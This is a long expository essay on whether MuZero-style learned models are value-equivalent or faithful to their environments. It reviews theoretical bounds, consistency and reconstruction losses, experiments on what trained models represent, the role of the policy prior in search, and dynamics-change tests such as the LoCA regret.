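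The constant is also large. With $K = 5$, a discount factor of 0.997 and, for example, $n = 10$, their formula gives a $C$ of about 4,800 even when $g$ is close to 1, its lowest possible value. The model's error could then be up to 69 times the square root of the loss. If rewards or transitions are random, even a perfect model has some loss, because individual returns differ from their average. So the bound explains why reducing this loss tends to produce value-equivalent models, but it guarantees very little about a particular trained network. It also applies only to a simplified version of the loss, as He and colleagues note.

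### One policy instead of all of them

The bound covers a single policy, the one the agent follows. The guarantee that planning with a model is optimal needs every deterministic policy.

In one respect the gap is smaller than it looks, because the proof averages over actions and MuZero's loss does not. The model that swaps the robot's two turns is value equivalent for a policy that chooses either turn with equal probability. But it predicts a value of 9 instead of 10 after a real left turn, and 10 instead of 9 after a real right turn. The averages match, but the squared error is 1 every time. So for actions the agent tries regularly, MuZero's loss is stricter than proper value equivalence for one policy.

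Neither condition restricts the model's predictions for actions the agent no longer tries. Once the robot has settled on turning left, its new recordings contain no right turns, so the model's value for the road could fall to 0 without increasing the loss on those recordings. This error does no harm while the bridge stands. But if the bridge collapsed, correcting only the prediction that changed would not be enough, because the planner would compute 0 for both turns and have no reason to take the road, which is worth 8.1.

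Grimm and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. Their version of MuZero periodically copies the parts of the network that output the policy and the value, and keeps 128 of these copies. An extra loss trains the model to predict the values of these past policies as well. The rewards in the recordings come from the current policy, so the program reweights them with a standard correction called V-trace to estimate what each past policy would have earned.

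The extra loss was tested on the 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of play per game and three training runs for each version, but without the store of old recordings that MuZero normally uses. It raised the average score in 32 games, lowered it in 21 and left it the same in 4. Some gains were large, such as in Road Runner, where the score rose from about 152,000 to 572,000. In James Bond, the score fell from about 23,000 to 14,000. The improvement across all the games was only narrowly statistically significant ($p = 0.044$).

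This is modest support for the theory. The experiment measured scores, so it doesn't show whether the model became accurate for more policies or the extra loss helped in some other way. Grimm and colleagues also note that a store of old recordings may bring some of the same benefit. The 128 past versions of one agent are a narrow sample, since they probably behave alike in many ways. He and colleagues found that MuZero's model is less accurate for policies that differ more from the one that gathered its data.

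### A bias against uncertain predictions

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always lead to the same next latent state. Some later systems use stochastic models, which sample the next latent state from a predicted distribution. Voelcker and colleagues showed in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the usual losses are uncalibrated for such models, meaning that the model with the lowest loss can be wrong even when the correct model is available and data are plentiful.

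The simplest case compares the value of a next state $\hat{s}'$ drawn from the model with the value of the real next state $s'$. The expected squared difference has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v(\hat{s}') - v(s'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}\,v(\hat{s}') - \mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big[v(\hat{s}')\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[v(s')\big]$$

The first part is the error that training should reduce. The second is the problem, because a model can lower it by making its predictions vary less than the real outcomes do. The third doesn't depend on the model.

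Suppose the bridge is icy. With probability 0.7 the robot gets across to a state worth 10, and otherwise it slides into the river, which is worth 0. The correct model predicts the expected value of 7 without error, but its variance adds 21 to the loss. A model in which the robot always gets across has no variance, and its error of 3 adds only 9, so the wrong model has the lower loss. If the road leads to a state that is certainly worth 8, a planner with the wrong model will choose the bridge, because it values the bridge at 10 instead of 7.

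To correct the loss, the program draws at least two next states from the model, estimates the variance of their values and subtracts the variance's contribution. In the example, the corrected loss is lowest when the model's probability of crossing is 0.7.

However, MuZero's loss also trains the value function, and this correction doesn't fully fix that training. Even a perfect stochastic model samples its outcome independently of the real one, so 42 percent of the time one is the far side of the bridge and the other is the river. Training then moves the value of one state towards a return the agent received from the other. If this were the only training signal, both states would end up with a value of 7. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the value function separately, on real states.

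Deterministic models have no variance to penalize. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the expected next value exactly even when the environment is random. The expected value lies between the lowest and highest state values, so if values vary continuously, some latent state has exactly that value. On the icy bridge, the model could always move to a latent state worth 7, although the robot never arrives anywhere worth 7. A model can have the lowest possible loss and always predict an outcome that never occurs. The theorem covers a single step and shows only that such a model exists, not that training will find it.

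In experiments on small, randomly generated environments with 50 states, the correction made no difference when transitions were nearly deterministic but reliably gave the most accurate values when they were more random. Voelcker and colleagues then trained agents on seven control tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog. They based the agents on TD-MPC, a planner that uses MuZero's loss but needs less computation, because they knew of no reliable public implementation of MuZero. The correction clearly helped the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks even though the simulator is deterministic, so the advantage can't have come from predicting random events.

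Every agent in the main comparison used an additional loss that compared predicted latent states with encodings of the real states. Without it, the agents failed completely on the humanoid tasks and struggled with the dog. Agents whose models were trained only with this loss also failed on the humanoid tasks. At least in these tasks, neither predicting values nor predicting latent states was enough on its own to learn a useful model.

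### Losses that tie the model to what the agent observes

This kind of addition is called a consistency loss. In its simplest form it adds the comparison that MuZero leaves out:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| s_t^k - h(o_1, \ldots, o_{t+k}) \big\|^2$$

Training treats the encoding $h$ in this term as a fixed target and adjusts the prediction to match it.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, added a version of this loss to MuZero and called the result EfficientZero. They argued that MuZero's own targets provide too little information to learn the dynamics from a small amount of play, because rewards are often rare and value estimates noisy. A latent state has at least a few hundred numbers, and each can serve as a target. For each of five predicted steps, EfficientZero passes the two latent states through a further small network and compares the directions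 of the resulting vectors.

EfficientZero trained on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play per game. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, its average score was 1.94 with the consistency loss and 0.88 without it. Removing either of its other two changes to MuZero lowered the score much less.

Ye and colleagues also trained decoders to turn latent states back into screen images. Both versions of the network produced good images from encodings of the current screen, but only the version with the consistency loss produced recognizable images from predicted latent states. This fits what one would expect from the loss alone, but it doesn't prove that the other version had lost the information. Its predicted latent states may have held the information in a form that the decoder couldn't use, and Ye and colleagues describe the problem as a shift between encoded and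 predicted latent states.

The loss does not always help. In experiments in *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark for planners of this type, it slowed early learning in tic-tac-toe, where consecutive positions differ in only one square. It can also conflict with the value loss when outcomes are random. A deterministic model that minimizes the squared error in latent states predicts the average of the possible encodings. On the icy bridge, this is a weighted average of the encodings of "across" and "in the river", and the value the network computes from it may not be 7. Voelcker and colleagues show that the two losses agree in general only if the value is a linear function of the latent state, plus a constant.

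A consistency loss doesn't make a model fully faithful either, because it only requires the model to predict what the encoder keeps, and an encoder trained along with the model may drop the ripples on the river. A reconstruction loss is stricter. It trains a decoder to reproduce each observation from the latent state and penalizes any difference, so if the observations include the ripples, the model has to predict them too. Schrittwieser and colleagues objected that earlier models trained to reproduce observations used most of their capacity on potentially irrelevant detail.

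Several recent MuZero-style planners use a consistency loss. According to *UniZero* (2024), which replaces MuZero's dynamics network with a transformer (the type of network behind language models), discrepancies in MuZero's latent states make its planning unstable. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) gives UniZero's loss as the usual three terms plus the squared error in the next latent state. COMET, the planner in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026), builds on the same training procedure, so these systems are not independent evidence that the field has settled on this approach.

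COMET goes further towards a faithful model. It represents a scene as a set of vectors, roughly one for each object. Its encoder learns from randomly collected images before the agent starts training, and then stays fixed. The encoder therefore cannot learn to ignore objects that don't affect reward, and the model has to predict those objects' next states too. None of these planners trains its model to reconstruct observations, although some of the encoders COMET can use were themselves trained earlier by reconstructing images.

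Other researchers still prefer the looser requirement. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals using recorded data, treats two predicted states as equivalent for a goal if they have the same value for reaching it. The method is motivated by the value equivalence principle but doesn't use MuZero's tree search.

### How faithful the objective alone makes a model

An agent's values generally aren't enough to work out its environment's dynamics, because different dynamics can produce the same values. But *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that, with a sufficiently rich set of goals and suitable rewards, only one set of dynamics fits. Its method also recovered accurate models from trained agents, even with very few goals. A robot that only ever drives to the depot can mistake the bridge for a tunnel and still get its values right. If it also had to learn the value of reaching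 the bridge, the road and the warehouse, the same mistake would produce wrong values.

MuZero usually trains on one game with one score, so how much the model must get right to achieve a low loss depends on the game. In Go, the value of a position and the best moves in it can depend on almost every stone. If the latent state lost information about a stone, predictions would often go wrong within five moves, so the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to represent the whole board. In an Atari game with a decorative background, the model can ignore much of the screen. The loss permits unfaithful models but does not always favour them, and a network may learn more of the true dynamics than the loss requires.

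At best, the objective alone ensures accurate rewards, values and search results for about five steps ahead, along the kinds of action sequences the agent has tried, under the dynamics in which it trained. Consistency and reconstruction losses require the model to predict more, but their targets come from the same recordings. A model that can reconstruct every frame of a robot walking under normal gravity will still predict motion under normal gravity after experimenters change the gravity.

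## What trained MuZero models represent

A value-equivalent model may predict events that never happen without harming planning, as long as the values it predicts are right. Wrong values are more serious because they can change which action looks best. Researchers have found both kinds of error in trained models.

### Two paths through the latent space

One way to look for false predictions is to compare two paths of latent states for the same recorded episode. One path comes from encoding every observation, and the other from encoding only the first observation and using the dynamics function to predict the later states from the actions the agent took. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plots both paths for Mountain Car, a small control task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth until it can climb out of a valley.

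The true state in Mountain Car is two numbers, the car's position and speed. The networks had latent states of four or eight numbers, which the researchers reduced to three dimensions and plotted. The encoder had recovered most of the true state space in a bent and stretched form. Two cars with almost the same position and speed can be many moves apart if only one has enough momentum to reach the top. The encoder placed such states far apart, so it had learned this much about the dynamics from rewards and search results alone.

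Across experiments, the predicted latent states repeatedly lay in a completely different region from the encoded ones, a gap that MuZero's loss permits.

The model's predictions may still have been right, because the two paths could describe the same positions of the car in different codes, both of which the prediction function has learned to use. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers "blindfolded" the agents, giving them a real observation only once every so many steps, so that in between they had to act on latent states from the dynamics function. Every version kept solving Mountain Car with observations up to 10 steps apart. With longer gaps most versions got worse, but one trained with a consistency loss still solved the task with 200 steps between observations. There was only one run per version, but the predicted latent states seem to have contained what the agent needed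 for at least ten steps, wherever they lay in the latent space.

De Vries and colleagues also tried adding a consistency loss or a decoder to MuZero. Both brought the two paths closer, and the consistency loss had the larger effect. In Mountain Car, where the only informative reward comes at the goal, both additions sped up learning, but plain MuZero reached the same final score. In Cart Pole, where rewards come at every step, neither helped. Plain MuZero solved Cart Pole in roughly 75 percent of runs, while an agent that searched with the true dynamics solved it consistently.

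### Positions decoded from latent states

A decoder can turn latent states back into boards or screens, which researchers can check by eye. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained five MuZero models with decoders, one each for 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (in which five stones in a row win), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

In the board games, the decoded positions were accurate for the current board and the first few predicted moves. After 20 predicted moves, some stones were blurry. In the Atari games, errors appeared sooner and mostly affected small or moving things such as the ball, the ghosts, the paddle and the score. The researchers also ran each model through whole episodes without any new observations. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded positions roughly followed the real game throughout. In the Atari games, they drifted away from it, but predictions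 five steps ahead, the length used in training, stayed close.

Decoding also worked less well for positions from the beginning of training, which the final agents no longer reached. The reconstructions added stones and left out bricks and ghosts. So even the encoder was less reliable in situations the agent no longer encountered.

The clearest false predictions came from inside the search, where MuZero can try illegal moves. In a Gomoku search that Guei and colleagues decoded, the boards were blurry at nodes reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or by playing on after the game was over. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, but MuZero still predicted a win for Black.

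To check whether this was typical, they took 500 games and ran the model for another 100 steps after the end of each. The values stayed accurate for about 10 steps. Training on positions past the end of a game explains part of this, but training rollouts were only five steps long. The accuracy matters for play because the share of search nodes beyond the end of the game grows as the end approaches and as the search gets larger. In these branches the transitions are false but the values are right, which value equivalence permits.

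However, these models differed from plain MuZero because their decoder trained together with the rest of the network. The decoder's loss pushed the latent states to keep whatever was needed to redraw the board or screen. This loss had a weight of 1 in the board games and 25 in the Atari games, and the researchers added a consistency loss only in the Atari games.

These choices made a large difference in Breakout. With decoder weights of 15 or less, the decoded screens were mostly wrong, and the consistency loss made them much clearer. In Go, every setting produced clear boards, apart from a few misplaced stones at weights below 1. The Go results are therefore probably informative about ordinary MuZero too, while an ordinary Breakout model may well contain less of the screen than the decoded pictures suggest. The added detail did little for play, as Breakout scores ranged from 331 to 384 across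 the settings with no clear trend. Training the decoder on a finished, frozen network would prevent it from influencing what the network represents.

A bad picture is also weak evidence that the latent state lacks information. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even from an encoding of the current screen. But the agent averaged about 359 points, which seems unlikely without some information about the ball's position. The ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. The latent state presumably contained the ball's position in a form that the policy could use but the decoder couldn't.

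### A larger state error and a smaller value error

In October 2026, *VPFlow* tested more directly whether false predictions hurt planning. Its method learns mostly from recordings of simulated robots and searches over predicted futures when it acts. The paper compared two versions of the model. One learned to predict latent states whose value matched the number of steps left to the goal. The other learned to predict latent states that matched the encoding of the state that actually followed.

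On the four datasets compared, the model trained to match states had a prediction error between ten and a hundred million times smaller than the value-trained model's, but it did not reach its goals more often on any of them. On "scene-play", in which a robot arm handles several objects, the value-trained model succeeded 78.4 percent of the time and the state-trained model 28.0 percent. On a task with a single cube and camera images, the value-trained model succeeded 79.2 percent of the time and the state-trained model zero percent.

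The zero is less informative than it looks because the encoder had collapsed in that task. It gave nearly the same latent state to every image, which made the next latent state very easy to predict but useless for planning. Adding a loss that discourages collapse improved the state-trained models on such image tasks but did not close the gap.

Collapse cannot explain the result on scene-play, because the model there has no encoder and uses its input, a list of physical quantities, directly as the latent state. One can therefore compare predicted states with real ones number by number, which removes the ambiguity in the Mountain Car plots. The value-trained model's predictions were much further off.

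*VPFlow* also reports errors along 16-step rollouts from successful episodes, in a version of scene-play with camera images. The value-trained model had the larger error in its latent states at every horizon, but typically the smaller error in value. Value error here is the difference between the value of a predicted latent state and the value of the encoded real one. Only the value-trained model had learned to estimate values from predicted latent states, which partly explains its smaller error. The error could also be small when both values are wrong by a similar amount. Still, the agent reached its goals with these predictions, so a model can be badly wrong about the next state and remain useful for planning.

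### How accurate the predicted rewards are

Jinke He and colleagues measured how accurate MuZero's predictions are in general, using three environments. They trained 30 agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole, 30 for 1 million steps on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently, and 20 for 500,000 steps on Breakout (although their table of settings lists only ten random seeds for Breakout). All three environments are deterministic and fully observable, so chance and hidden information don't explain the prediction errors.

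Their measure compares the rewards that a sequence of $h$ actions really earns with the rewards that the model predicts for it:

$$\left|\, \sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} \big( u_{t+k} - r_t^k \big) \right|$$

As before, $u_{t+k}$ is the real reward and $r_t^k$ the predicted one. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the discount factor was 0.997. If the pole stays up for ten steps but the model predicts it falls after six, the error is about 3.9. The error for a policy is the absolute value of the average difference over the action sequences the policy would choose. The measure uses only predicted rewards, so it tests the model without the value network.

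He and colleagues started with the easiest case, evaluating the policy that had collected the training data in states the agent visits. They looked no further ahead than the training rollouts did (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The errors were close to zero for one or two steps but grew steadily with the horizon. They conclude that the models cannot be fully value equivalent, since they are inaccurate even for the policy that produced their data.

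The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the larger the model's prediction error. This held in all three environments and at every stage of training the researchers checked. At each sampled state, they ranked every possible sequence by how likely the agent was to choose it, using all 256 sequences of eight left or right pushes in Cart Pole and all sequences of four actions in the other two environments. The pattern seemed to get stronger as training went on, possibly because the agents' choices became more predictable and their recordings less varied.

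No sensible agent would try many of those sequences, so errors about them might not matter. The researchers therefore also tested the models on better behaviour that the agent had not yet learned. They used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. Such errors limit what a search can discover, because even a deeper search may not find a better policy if the model gets its value wrong.

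This effect was small in Breakout over five steps, which is probably too short for different policies to produce noticeably different rewards. Over 50 steps, the mismatch between models and policies from different stages was clearer in every environment, though errors had also built up over many more steps than the training rollouts contained.

### Why the policy prior helps

If the model is accurate only for familiar behaviour, search should work well only while it stays close to that behaviour. He and colleagues tested this by running MuZero's search in four ways. It used either the learned model or the true simulator, and either the trained policy prior or a uniform prior that favours no action. In all four, they replaced the value network with random playouts inside whichever model the search was using, so that a good value network could not cover up for a bad model. The results with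 the learned model were as follows:

| | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, trained prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Some success, but far below the true simulator | Better than following the prior without search |
| Lunar Lander | Complete failure | Better than following the prior without search |
| Breakout | Complete failure | No better than following the prior without search |

Even where the learned model improved on the prior, it did so much less than the true simulator.

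The random playouts make this a harsh test. They consist largely of unlikely actions, and they could extend the search to 128 steps ahead in Lunar Lander, although the model was trained on 10-step rollouts. MuZero normally uses a value estimate instead of a playout, so its errors have fewer steps in which to build up.

With the true simulator, a good prior mainly saves time, because enough simulations eventually find the good actions anyway. The gap between the trained and the uniform prior therefore closes fairly quickly as simulations are added. With the learned model, the gap was larger in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and extra simulations did not close it quickly. The prior seems to help there in another way as well. It imitates the earlier searches that chose the actions in the training data, so it mostly steers the search towards actions that the model has had many chances to learn about.

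Jinke He and colleagues checked this explanation in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the trained prior, the search's visit counts stayed closer to the prior's probabilities, and its simulated trajectories had smaller errors than with the uniform prior. The trained prior also keeps the search close to the actions the agent already favors.

*VPFlow* found a similar pattern with a different kind of search. Without search, its policy succeeded 28.0 percent of the time on average over 30 datasets. Adding a search over arbitrary action sequences lowered this to 10.0 percent. The same search algorithm reached 40.2 percent when it varied only the random input to a policy that had learned to stay close to the recorded actions. On some datasets, searching for longer eventually lowered the success rate even though predicted progress towards the goal kept rising, which suggests that the search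 was exploiting errors in the model and value estimates.

MuZero's value network has the same weakness as its model. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, replaced MuZero's usual search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignored the prior and chose the action with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed with any amount of it, even when it used the true simulator. The simulator's transitions and rewards are correct, so the value estimates must have been at fault. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, has five actions, so five simulations can try each one once. Choosing among the five by estimated value did much worse than following the prior.

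The two experiments test the learned model and the value network separately. Search without the prior failed when it used the learned model without a value network, and also when it used the value network with a perfect model. The tasks differed, but both failures likely occurred because neither the learned model nor the value network had much training data on actions that the agent avoids.

### Why the errors do not ruin MuZero's play

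Guei and colleagues offer another reason why MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model, which is that its search averages many estimates. Suppose each of $n$ simulations returns the true value $\mu$ of an action plus an error $\delta_i$. The average is then

$$\mu + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

If the errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, they partly cancel out. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive predictions were much more accurate than single predictions. In Gomoku the error of the averages levelled off at about 0.2. Averaging made little difference in Pong, apparently because the predictions there were consistently too high or consistently too low. (Such an error may still be harmless, because it doesn't change the ranking of the actions if it is the same for all of them.)

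However, the researchers measured these averages along the moves of real games, where the model performs best. They did not show that errors cancel out for moves the agent rarely makes, where He and colleagues found the largest errors.

Larger searches give some indication of the limits of averaging. In Go and Gomoku, Guei and colleagues' agents kept getting stronger with more simulations. In Pong, the number of simulations made no difference because the agent already had the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once a search ran to thousands of simulations. These results roughly match the decoded pictures, in which predictions were more accurate for the board games, but the comparison covers only five games.

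### How much search adds to a trained agent

MuZero uses search to produce targets for the policy prior and to choose moves both during and after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, setting the score of a random policy to 0 and that of full MuZero to 100. An agent that acted without search and looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets had a median score of 46.7. The table shows the effect of adding deeper search during training, still with no search at test time.

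| Task | Search for targets | Search for training moves | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid (standing) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Go, 9-by-9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
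| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

Search during training accounts for most of the benefit. By the end of training, the prior alone scores close to full MuZero in six of the eight tasks. In the other two, Acrobot and Go, an agent that stops searching loses much of its score. In a separate evaluation of finished agents, which left out Go, search improved performance by 7.4 percentage points. With 625 simulations, many more than in training, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual setting.

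Training didn't always require deep search either. Looking two steps ahead was enough to learn a reasonably good prior, even in Sokoban and Go. For most of these tasks, testing the finished agent's behaviour largely means testing its prior. Whether such limited search still counts as planning is discussed later.

Hamrick and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with an added loss for reconstructing observations. Final scores barely changed in the five tasks they tried, though learning sped up earlier in four of them. The main exception was the Acrobot agent that used search only to produce training targets. It earned almost no reward with the plain model but began to earn rewards with the reconstruction loss. The plain model had apparently been too poor to produce useful targets in that task, so its values were wrong as well as its states.

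In familiar tasks, replacing the learned model with the true simulator helped surprisingly little, raising scores by a median of about 2 percentage points over full MuZero with 25 or more simulations. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, but the simulator also contains information the screen does not show, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

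The simulator made more of a difference when the environment was new to the agent. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman, and tested them on new mazes. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and beyond that performance dropped sharply. With the simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But their scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new type of maze, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Because the simulator's predictions about the new mazes were correct, the shortfall came from the value function and the policy prior, which the agents had learned in other mazes and which still guided the search.

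## Changing the environment to test for planning: designs and results

Hamrick and colleagues tested agents in new mazes but kept the rules of movement the same. A dynamics-change test alters those rules. Experimenters can hide the change, let the agent experience it in only one place, or show it in the agent's observations, and each option requires something different of the model.

### Hidden, local and visible changes

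In a hidden-change test, experimenters switch off learning and then alter something that the observations don't show, such as gravity in the walking task. The agent can notice the change only through the effects of its own actions. Its model therefore has to infer the new dynamics from recent history, which an agent that trained under a single gravity has had no reason to learn. (In some experiments, such as those in *JEPA-TTT* (2026), the change is hidden but the planner's model keeps training after it.)

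*Fast Adaptation via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (2020) describes an agent built for such changes. The agent trains on many versions of a simulated task, such as ant-like robots with different leg lengths, and is then tested on a new one. It follows one of its pretrained policies for a few steps, and a network turns the resulting transitions into a vector that describes the dynamics. The agent uses this vector to compute which policy should earn the most reward, then follows that policy until the episode ends. The procedure doesn't predict where individual actions lead, so an agent can adapt to a hidden change without planning in the sense used here.

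In a local-change test, the agent keeps learning but experiences the change in only one part of the environment. Suppose the delivery robot starts every run on the collapsed bridge and falls into the river, and the experimenters then put it back at the fork. The robot has to correct its model's prediction about the bridge, keep what it learned earlier about the road it no longer visits, and use the corrected prediction at the fork. A stored-policy robot has had no new experience at the fork, so it still turns left.

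In a visible-change test, the observation shows what is different, such as a wall in a new place. Learning can be turned off during the test because the observation gives the agent the information it needs. For planning to work, the model must have learned a general rule, such as that walls block movement wherever they stand. After training in a single maze, it may have learned only which moves fail from which squares. Success is harder to interpret than in a local-change test, since a stored-policy agent trained on thousands of mazes may have learned to steer around any wall it sees.

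### A definition of agency based on adaptation

These tests assume that a system acting to bring about a result will act differently when that result requires it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

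Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. Now suppose the ice changes so that $p$ is 0.25. Choosing left then gives a chance of 0.7, so a mouse that wants the cheese should switch to left.

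The mouse can switch only if it is aware of the change, which might happen if it runs the same maze many times under the new conditions. In their experiments, Kenton and colleagues account for this by distinguishing interventions made before an agent selects its policy, to which it can adapt, from interventions made afterwards, to which it cannot. A hidden change with learning switched off is usually of the second kind, so failing to adapt to it doesn't count against agency under their definition.

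Whether something counts as an agent under this definition also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat carries on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy with frozen weights is in general not an agent, while the training process that produced it is.

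They add a useful control, in which the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that had been adapting to the ice to get the cheese should then stop responding to changes in the ice. If its behaviour still varies with the ice, something else explains the variation. The same control would help in tests of artificial agents, whose behaviour can change after an intervention just because the new situation disrupts it.

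However, this definition covers any way of adapting. A model-free algorithm will find the new best policy if it retrains for long enough in the changed environment, and its training process counts as an agent. To separate planning from relearning, a test has to limit what the agent can relearn from direct experience.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test does this with a one-way passage. In the original version, from *The LoCA Regret*, the environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends, and reaching either one ends the episode. Near T1 is a passage that the agent can enter but not leave, so an agent that starts beyond it sees only the area around T1. Training has three phases:

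| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where the agent starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Across the whole environment |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only beyond the passage, near T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Across the whole environment |

The change is small, but it reverses the best policy almost everywhere. The simplest version is a grid of 25 by 4 squares with a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward loses half its value in about 23 steps. In Phase 1, the agent should head for T1 unless T1 is at least 23 steps further away than T2. From Phase 2 on, the same rule applies with T1 and T2 swapped. An agent with a good model can work out the new policy during Phase 2 without going near T2.

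Scoring takes place in Phase 3. At regular intervals the experimenters pause learning, start the agent about halfway between the goals, and record the fraction of runs $f_i$ that reach T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1 - f_i)\,\Delta_{\text{train}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. If evaluations come every 500 steps and the fractions are 0, 0.5 and then always 1, the regret is $500 + 250 = 750$. An agent that heads for T2 from the first evaluation has a regret of 0.

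*The LoCA Regret* reports results on the grid for several simple methods that store their estimates in tables. The next table gives their regret in thousands of training steps, with a number for learning the final task from scratch as a comparison.

| Method | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model with full planning | 7.29 | 0 |
| Same, with five times as many states to learn | 32.98 | 0 |
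| Model, updating one state's value per step | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Sarsa (no model) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning (no model) | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| One-step model, limited planning | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| Two-step model, limited planning | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| Five-step model, limited planning | 34.51 | 34.77 |

The second row shows why the test begins with a long first phase. The extra states differ only in an irrelevant random feature, which makes the model much slower to learn. Learning the task from scratch takes the planner longer than it takes Sarsa, a standard method that stores a value for each action. But once the planner has learned its model, it adapts perfectly, so the LoCA regret doesn't penalize it for learning slowly. (The last three methods used a lower learning rate and weaker planning than the full planner, so the fairest comparison is among the three.)

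With a longer prediction step in the model, the agent learned faster from scratch but adapted worse. A two-step model predicts where the agent will be after it takes a given action and then one more step of its normal behaviour. After Phase 1, the agent normally heads for T1, so if its first step is towards T2, the model predicts that its second will bring it back to where it started. The model therefore contains almost no route to T2, and lowering the reward at T1 doesn't create one. The one-step model doesn't have this problem because it predicts only the immediate result of the action.

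### MuZero on Mountain Car

*The LoCA Regret* also applied the test to MuZero in Mountain Car. T1 was the usual goal at the top of the hill, and T2 was a near standstill at the bottom of the valley. The experimenters created the one-way passage by making every action push the car uphill once it was close to the top. Sarsa had a LoCA regret of 7.30 thousand steps, and MuZero's best result was 2.24 thousand.

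That result depended on the settings. MuZero's regret ranged from 2.24 to 6.12 across the six configurations the paper lists. The amount of random noise mixed into the policy prior at the root of the search mattered most. With a noise fraction of 0.1, the search stayed close to familiar actions and the regret was about 6. A fraction of 0.2 gave the best results, and at 0.6 or above MuZero no longer learned the right policy. Raising the number of simulations from 50 to 100 made little difference.

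MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa but less well than a full planner on the grid. The paper's tentative explanation is that parts of MuZero depend on the policy it has been following, as the two-step and five-step models do. MuZero's dynamics function predicts one step at a time for whatever action it receives, but its value estimates describe the returns of its recent behaviour. The search needs those estimates here because the task takes 80 to 120 steps and a search of 50 simulations can look at most 50 steps ahead.

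None of these experiments changed the dynamics. The general description of the test allows the transitions to change in a small region, but in the tasks used, every action leads to the same place before and after the change, and only the reward at T1 differs. An agent can therefore pass these tests without ever correcting its predictions about the next state. MuZero's regret of 2.24 is evidence about how well it adapts when a reward drops, but at best indirect evidence about how it would respond to a change in transitions, such as a collapsed bridge.

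### A stricter verdict and four causes of failure

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) revised the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. Two of them had helped design the original, but they were quite critical of its regret measure. It depends on arbitrary choices, such as the time limit and the starting area, and in a random environment even the best policy will sometimes reach the wrong goal. Their main objection is to scoring in Phase 3, when the agent is exploring the whole environment again, which lets most algorithms relearn. Better exploration or a better state representation would also lower the regret.

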